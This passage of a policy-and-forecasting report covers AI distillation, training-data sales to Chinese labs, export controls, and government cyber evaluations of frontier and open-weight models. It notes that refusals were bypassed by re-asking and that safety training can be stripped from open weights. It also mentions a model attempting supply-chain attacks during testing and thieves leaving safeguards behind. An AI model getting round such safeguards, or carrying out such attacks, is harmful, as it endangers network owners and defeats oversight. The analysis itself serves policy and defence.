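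Checking identities is hard because distillers use proxies and false accounts. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to distillers. If its detector catches 99% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest accounts, it would flag 990 distillers and 9,990 honest customers. About ten of every eleven accounts it suspended would then be honest. Any service with few distillers among many customers has this problem. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging an account would flag fewer honest customers but miss more distillers.

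Companies can instead make their answers less useful for training. Programs that use Claude send the earlier conversation with each new request, so a distiller could rewrite it to get more out of the model. Zhou reports that Anthropic now prevents users from editing this history, which limits one way of extracting the model's reasoning. Such measures make distillation harder without identifying anyone, but they protect only one company at a time, and Moonshot had reportedly moved on to Google's and Meta's models by November. Sharing threat information, as the House committees recommend, addresses this weakness, but it cannot prevent distillation from open-weight models, which anyone can download.

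Anthropic's preferred remedy is tighter control of chips. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July the company urged the government to use such controls to extend the American lead, arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation. This reasoning is sounder than it may seem, because a developer must still train on the distilled answers, and the reinforcement learning that follows needs many chips.

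### Expert-built training data

American law hardly restricts the sale of practice tasks to China. Dagher wants to change this by building on the Justice Department's programme on bulk personal data. In an executive order of February 2024, President Biden declared it a national security threat for China and other "countries of concern" to acquire Americans' personal data in bulk. By April 2025 the department had rules in place, with civil and criminal penalties.

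These rules do not cover practice tasks as they stand. Section 202.249 excludes "data that does not relate to an individual", including trade secrets. A simulated accounting firm with invented clients relates to nobody, so a vendor may sell it to Alibaba. Dagher proposes three steps:

1. The president signs a new order that declares the supply of AI development services to countries of concern a national emergency.
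2. The Justice Department writes a rule that bans sales of listed kinds of data, from expert demonstrations to RL environments, to a list of Chinese developers.
3. For every other customer, the vendor has to find out who owns the company and what it will train. The vendor is liable if it ignores obvious signs.

Dagher's proposal covers data that a vendor makes to a customer's specification, but not publicly available datasets, because a ban on services is easier to defend legally than a ban on information. The First Amendment protects speech, and the emergency-powers law behind the programme exempts "informational materials".

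This limit may exclude much of the trade. Many of the products that Chinese labs buy are ready-made datasets. These are neither public nor made to one customer's specification, and a court might well treat them as information. Whoever drafts a rule would have to address such datasets, because otherwise vendors could move their Chinese customers to standard products.

Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, has proposed a simpler approach that needs no new theory of data as an export. He told the New York Post that vendors should not "package up our best human expertise" for companies tied to the Chinese military, and that those that do should not get government contracts. The Post article, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026), names Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing. But McCaul's approach would work only if a vendor values its government work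 more than its Chinese sales. Surge's contracts with the US Army and Air Force were small, and Mercor reportedly won its first known government contract only in July, according to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026). AfterQuery receives at least $50 million a year from China, so it would need large government contracts to make leaving that market worthwhile.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times replied within two days. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026) argued that the trade follows cost, quality and efficiency, that breaking it up would raise prices for everyone, and that American restrictions only strengthen China's drive for self-reliance. It also described American companies as strong in "high-end, expert-level" data work and Chinese companies as strong in cheap, basic annotation on a large scale. The newspaper thus agrees with Dagher that American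 companies make the better data, even though it has good reason to play down China's dependence.

### Would a ban on data sales work?

Finished tasks are easy to copy, so one leak can defeat a ban. This objection is strong for old data but weaker for new data, because developers keep needing new tasks that target their current model's mistakes, and stealing old tasks doesn't give them a source of new ones. It therefore makes sense to aim a ban at the continuing service that supplies new tasks, as Dagher does, even though this leaves gaps elsewhere.

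Resale is a bigger problem, because a Chinese lab could buy through a company in Singapore. It could also buy from vendors in Australia or India. Dagher replies that data vendors can check their customers much more easily than an AI company can check millions of users, because they have only a handful of customers, all well known. Dagher would also use existing rewards for whistleblowers, who can receive 10% to 30% of the penalties. The industry employs tens of thousands of contractors who might come forward. These measures could catch an American vendor that ignores signs of resale, but they wouldn't affect an Australian vendor that hires the same kinds of expert. A ban without allied countries would therefore mostly move the work abroad.

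The cost to American vendors depends on which figures are right. Mercor would lose about 2% of its revenue. The industry would lose much more if the six largest Chinese labs really spend $500 million a year, which is about a fifth of Mercor's and Surge's combined sales. Mercor's sales in the first half of 2026 imply about $1.2 billion a year, and Z Finance cites a Forbes figure of about $1.2 billion for Surge in 2024. Vendors use such revenue to hire experts and build tools that also benefit American labs. Still, they would be losing the smaller market in a fast-growing industry, and American demand would probably fill the gap within a year.

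The hardest objection to answer is that a ban would give Chinese suppliers the customers they need to learn. Huxiu estimates that China's data companies are six months to a year behind Silicon Valley's in attracting money. American vendors became good by serving demanding customers, and a ban would force ByteDance or Alibaba to become such customers for Chinese suppliers. But these suppliers are already growing fast without a ban. Alibaba reportedly led the investment in UniPat while American vendors were still free to sell, so a ban would speed up a process that has already begun.

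Z Finance's account of subcontracting and padded datasets suggests that the Chinese industry will take longer to become skilled and reliable than to attract money and customers. A ban now might deprive Chinese developers of good tasks in office work, law and finance for a year or two, and for less time in coding, where models already build many of the tasks. The case for a ban gets weaker with each year that Washington waits.

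### China's own controls

China is also moving to restrict AI exports. On 16 October 2026 it published draft controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover running a restricted model on computers overseas, but not using one from abroad through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk reported in October that companies must register exports of technologies on the draft list in advance until the final list takes effect.

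The exemptions are sensible because no government can recall a model people have already downloaded. They also leave China's main source of influence abroad largely unrestricted. American companies such as Cursor have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and the House committees warn that this dependence will grow. The committees also mention reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, American developers would lose cheap models to build on and to use as teachers, but the largest developers have stronger models of their own.

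Export controls may cover training data next. Dagher reports that China's commerce ministry has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting transfers of their key training data out of the country. Restrictions would protect records that foreigners cannot easily recreate, but they could also hurt the companies, because a developer that trains on rented chips in Malaysia has to send its data there. If Washington also restricts access to those chips, both governments will be limiting the same overseas training.

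### Slowing a rival or speeding up its substitutes

Supporters and opponents of export controls often cite the same facts. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its chips are weaker. DeepSeek could not finish a training run on Huawei's chips, and Moonshot ran short of chips to serve Kimi K3's customers. Supporters see these as signs that controls on chips and chipmaking machines work. So much smuggling and renting of chips abroad would be hard to explain if the controls did not work.

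Opponents answer that Chinese companies have learned to use less computing power because chips are scarce. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), several analysts credit efficiency as well as distillation for the narrowing gap. Controls have also given Huawei customers who might otherwise have stayed with Nvidia, and their orders pay for Huawei's next generation of chips. Beijing now limits H200 imports even when Washington is willing to sell. Both sides can cite those limits, because controls may have started China's drive for its own chips, but relaxing them no longer stops it.

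The disagreement is partly about time. Suppose China can make one unit of computing power a year and import four. Without controls, its own output grows by half each year. Controls stop the imports, but its output then doubles every year. The table shows how much new computing power it gets each year in both cases.

| Year | With controls | Without controls, imports stay at four | Without controls, imports double yearly |
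|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.3 | 18.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.4 | 35.4 |
| 5 | 16 | 9.1 | 69.1 |

If imports would have stayed flat without the controls, the controls backfire in the fourth year. If imports would have grown as fast as the protected industry, the controls never backfire, even though they make that industry grow much faster. The numbers are invented, but flat imports (the third column) seem less realistic, because Chinese companies would have bought a share of Nvidia's fast-growing output. Huawei does not come close to matching that output, even in Epoch AI's optimistic case.

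More efficient methods do not change this conclusion much, because American developers can use the ones that Chinese companies publish and have more chips to run them on. Methods that Chinese companies invent because of the shortage would make up for the missing chips only if American developers could not copy them.

On present evidence, chip controls slow Chinese developers more than they help them, at least until about 2030. The argument is weaker for inputs that can be replaced faster. A new chip industry takes a decade or more to build, but a new data vendor can become useful within a year or two, and a developer that loses one teacher model can start on another within weeks. A ban on data sales could therefore backfire early if it creates Chinese suppliers that soon learn to do the work as well as American ones. Controls on model outputs are unlikely to do much good or harm because developers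 get around them so quickly.

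## What this means for forecasting dangerous capabilities

Export controls mostly delay dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The value of that delay depends on how long a capability takes to spread beyond whoever reaches it first. A forecast has to cover more than the best model in each country, because a criminal gang can use a model it could never have trained.

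### Three routes to a dangerous capability

A developer can train at the frontier, follow the leader with reinforcement learning and distillation, or adapt an open-weight model that somebody else trained.

| Route | Inputs needed | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| Training at the frontier | Roughly a million advanced chips, unreleased models to learn from, expert-built tasks, large research teams | A few US labs |
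| Following with RL and distillation | Thousands of chips or more, a strong starting model, a teacher, environments and graders | Chinese labs, companies such as Cursor, some middle powers |
| Adapting an open-weight model | A downloaded model, rented chips, software that lets the model use tools | All of the above, and small groups |

At the end of 2025, all of China's developers and their customers together had only about 1.6 times as much compute as OpenAI, so following the leading labs is the more realistic route for a Chinese lab.

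Middle powers can follow too. The K2 Team in Abu Dhabi pretrained its own models, so the necessary skills exist outside the United States and China. But a government in a hurry has little reason to pretrain its own model while it can download Kimi K3, unless it expects the supply of open-weight models to stop. Most governments could easily afford to train such a model further. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3, which started from a Zhipu model, took roughly 740,000 chip-hours to train, which would cost about $1.8 million at $2.50 an hour.

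Small groups may not need to train a model at all. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill 18 H100s, but renting those costs about $45 an hour. Safety training is not much of an obstacle either. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people who have a model's parameters can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

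### Why capabilities spread at different speeds

Hacking suits reinforcement learning because software can check the result. A developer can hide a file on a sealed-off computer, tell the model to break in, and give a reward of 1 if it returns the file's contents. Developers can build many such tasks from published security flaws. Once engineers have built the environment, the developer needs only compute and a model that sometimes succeeds.

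Models may gain some hacking skill without being trained for it. AISI thinks this skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Kimi K3 suggests that this effect is limited, because it codes well but was much weaker at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. Anthropic's filters may have kept exploits out of the answers K3 learned from, but they cannot stop Moonshot from building its own hacking tasks and training on them.

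An open-weight model can catch up on written knowledge about as quickly in biology as in other subjects, because exam questions have answer keys. GLM-5.2 already scores slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on graduate-level science questions. Laboratory skill is harder to train. Experiments take time and money, so developers can grade far fewer rollouts with them than with software. Much of the skill is also tacit, such as noticing early that a cell culture is going wrong. People learn this by practice and seldom write it down, so neither the web nor a stronger model's answers contain much of it.

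Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Widespread uses include literature review, writing and coding, all desk work. A forecast for biology should therefore estimate separately when a model will give good advice and whether the person receiving it could carry it out.

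Specialised biological models are an exception to the idea that dangerous capabilities appear first in the largest models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. A university group could afford that much compute, so forecasts based only on the largest training runs would miss such a model.

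AI research is a third case. A program can check whether a new training method works, but each check requires a training run. Developers with more chips could therefore test more ideas, even if every developer had equally good AI researchers.

### Kimi K3's hacking results

Measurements of hacking ability are unusually good because British and American government testers test one model after another on the same simulated networks. Their joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

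| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Flaws in Chrome's V8 engine for which the model wrote an exploit that runs any code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. The two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. The testers turned off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

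A long attack magnifies small differences in reliability. If every step were equally hard, K3's average of 17 steps would mean that it got each step right about 95.8% of the time, and the American models' average of 28.5 would mean 99.3%. On the same assumption, K3 would finish a quarter of its runs and the American models about 80%. All of them finished somewhat fewer, so some steps are probably much harder than others.

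A one-in-ten success rate is useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If the runs are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that a long run costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for Anthropic's Opus models. At K3's higher prices, 22 runs might cost $3,000 to $4,000. On a real network, each failure might alert somebody. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers planted a path for the attacker to find.

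K3's lag depends on the measure used. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. By average steps, K3 was about level with Opus 4.6, which was five months old when K3 appeared. Measured by the first complete attack, K3 was only 100 days behind Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the range. K3 had not reached the top level on browser exploits.

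### When an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI estimates that open-weight models generally lag the best models by four to seven months. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of models from 2025.

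A newer estimate falls at the upper end of the range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matches the closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's combined index of hacking tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the result in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January, so they seem to be further behind in hacking than in most other things.

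The leaders have meanwhile beaten a much harder test. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows many of the usual recommendations for cyber defence. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), nobody planted a way in, and both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

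| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, but even that rate would be alarming. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to place both models at its "Critical" level. OpenAI defines that level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

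Adding AISI's lag to the release dates gives a rough forecast. The middle column uses six months, the lower end of Barry's estimate.

| Model to match | Released | After 4 months | After 6 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | January 2027 | March 2027 | April 2027 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | mid-November 2026 | mid-March 2027 | mid-May 2027 | mid-June 2027 |

For the question of when anyone can download a model that beats Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra is the better starting point, because it solved the range first. Matching GPT-6.2 Astra's speed and cost would take longer. Both rows rest on several assumptions:

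- **The lag holds after a large jump.** AISI measured it against models released by February 2026, and warns that it does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the bigger advances that followed. The jump to GPT-6 Astra was also large. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39%.
- **Long attacks spread as fast as short tasks.** GLM-5.2 lagged further behind on The Last Ones than on short tasks, which favours the later dates.
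- **Chinese developers keep to their schedules.** Z.ai's GLM-5.5 has reportedly slipped to early 2027 or later, and Kimi K4 may not appear before the middle of the year.
- **Somebody publishes the parameters.** Moonshot did so with K3, under a custom licence, as TechInformed confirms. A developer with a much more dangerous model might keep it private, or Beijing might insist on it.

January 2027 therefore looks too early. Spring or summer is more plausible, and the reported delays could push the date into the second half of the year. These dates are for beating a test that had no active defenders and in which a setup error gave the models extra starting access. Breaking into a well-run bank could take longer.

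### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz and colleagues explain why a capability can spread quickly while the same few companies stay ahead. They write the performance of a model as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *i* is the money spent on training compute, *f*ₕ converts money into operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Better chips improve *f*ₕ and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ. This has two effects. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level, so more people can reach it. The performance effect raises the level that each budget can buy, including the largest budget.

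Suppose a capability takes $1 billion of compute today, and chips and algorithms together triple what a dollar achieves every year.

| Years from now | Cost of today's capability | What $1 billion would buy, at today's efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion of training |
| 2 | $111 million | $9 billion of training |
| 4 | $12 million | $81 billion of training |
| 6 | $1.4 million | $729 billion of training |

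After four years a mid-sized company can afford the capability, but by then the leader has something far better. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors usually discover dangerous capabilities first. Governments can then build defences before others catch up, provided the leaders test their models and share what they learn.

This forecast has been largely accurate about the leaders. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first to complete Zero Energy. Both companies have far more compute than Moonshot or Z.ai, which make the leading open-weight models. Access has also widened, but much faster than in the example, where a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget has to wait about two years. Open-weight models have been following within months.

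Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that people can use only the AI systems they train themselves, an assumption they later relax to allow for open releases and theft. Open releases change the order in which capabilities spread. In the basic model, a capability reaches mid-sized developers first and individuals years later, but when Moonshot openly releases an AI system, individuals get it almost as soon as Moonshot's own customers do.

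Signs emerged in the second half of 2026 that attackers were using this access. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise since September. The agency blamed ready-made hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new.

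This fits another idea in the paper, the performance ceiling. Once a model can reliably break into a badly maintained server, a better model adds little for that purpose, and followers catch up with the leader. Benchmarks have a ceiling too. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so no later model can show a lead there. The capability needed to attack organisations with poor security may already be widespread, and a forecast about the frontier will not tell those organisations much.

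Defenders can use the leaders' models to find flaws before weaker models do, as Pilz and colleagues suggest. But attackers can also use a published fix to locate the original flaw. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 used fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users to work out how to exploit the original flaws. It built working exploits for six versions at about $1,000 each, Bogaart and colleagues report. Defenders therefore need enough time for users to install the fix, which a hospital with old computers may do long after the fix is written.

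### Laws that count training operations

Governments have often used training compute to decide which models need special oversight. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. GPT-4 was the first model to pass that threshold, in 2023, so the threshold once separated frontier models from the rest fairly well.

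Reinforcement learning weakens the link between total operations and capability. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1's RL stage used only 6% of the operations set as the EU threshold. Even with pretraining included, R1 reached about a third of that threshold.

The rules also leave a gap for companies that adapt somebody else's model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a third is more than five times the compute used in R1's RL stage. A company could add a great deal of hacking skill to a large open-weight model and stay well below that threshold.

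Compute that people use when running a model does not count toward the threshold. A run of 100 million tokens on a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the threshold. Yet extra tokens can substitute for training. By Toby Ord's figures, generating three times as many tokens helps about as much as using ten times the RL compute. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in what they achieve, depending on how much compute their users run them with.

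Lawmakers have several possible repairs:

1. They can count every stage of training. The AI Act's recitals already include synthetic data and fine-tuning. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and explicitly counts reinforcement learning and later modifications. This makes the sum more accurate but leaves out compute spent in use.
2. They can change the number. The Commission has the power to do so, but a lower threshold would bring in many harmless models and a higher one would miss more models like R1.
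3. They can test capabilities directly. The AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model on other grounds, including its benchmark results. Testers would have to decide how many tokens a model may use, since a small allowance can hide what it can do.
4. They can regulate companies as well as models. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That suits a company with powerful unreleased models, but it would miss a small group that adapts a downloaded one.

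Regulating companies makes the most sense for training at the frontier, because few companies can afford it and regulators can find them. Open-weight models need capability tests before release, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Training compute can still be an easy way to choose which models to test. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That is a serious omission, given how attackers in Britain have been using open models.

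### What six months is worth when research speeds up

A lag in months is a poor measure of the difference in ability unless the leader's speed stays the same. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal Anthropic data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

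If progress is twice as fast, AISI's lag of four to seven months would cover as much progress as eight to fourteen months did at the old pace. That is more than the six to ten months AISI measured in 2025, so open-weight models could be further behind in ability even though the lag in months has shrunk. But METR's figure concerns one company, and "well-specified" excludes much of what makes real work hard.

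AISI's own measurements of hacking ability support this. It estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it put the doubling time for this length at eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded earlier projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A follower six months behind the leader can handle tasks about 60% as long as the leader's if the length doubles every eight months, but only about 40% as long if it doubles every 4.7 months.

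What happens next depends on whether the followers also speed up. Suppose a follower starts six months behind a leader that keeps progressing at twice the old pace.

| Follower's speed, relative to the old pace | Lag after one year |
|---|---|
| The same | 12 months |
| 1.5 times | 9 months |
| Twice | 6 months |

Compute gives the leader an advantage here, because AI systems doing research need chips both to run and to carry out experiments. The leader can also use its best model internally before anyone else has access to it. If that advantage grows, the forecast date for matching GPT-6 Astra is too early, and later forecasts based on the same lag would be too early by even more.

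Imitation has the opposite effect. A follower can buy access to strong models and use them to help with research as well as to teach its own models, as Alibaba did when it used Claude to help build RL environments. It can also read published research and hire people who know the unpublished methods. In 2023, Pilz and colleagues thought efficiency improvements were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies, because the leading developers had stopped publishing many details.

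Labs behind the frontier can build on one another's openly released models. A single developer's open release can therefore determine when a dangerous capability becomes available to everyone, so the average lag of Chinese labs matters less for misuse than the lag of the best Chinese lab that publishes its model weights.

Theft is the hardest of these to forecast. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, less than the four terabytes that hackers claimed to have taken from Mercor. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but would skip the years of research and the training run. The thief could also leave behind any safeguards that run as separate software. For that model, the lag would fall from months to the time needed to copy the files.
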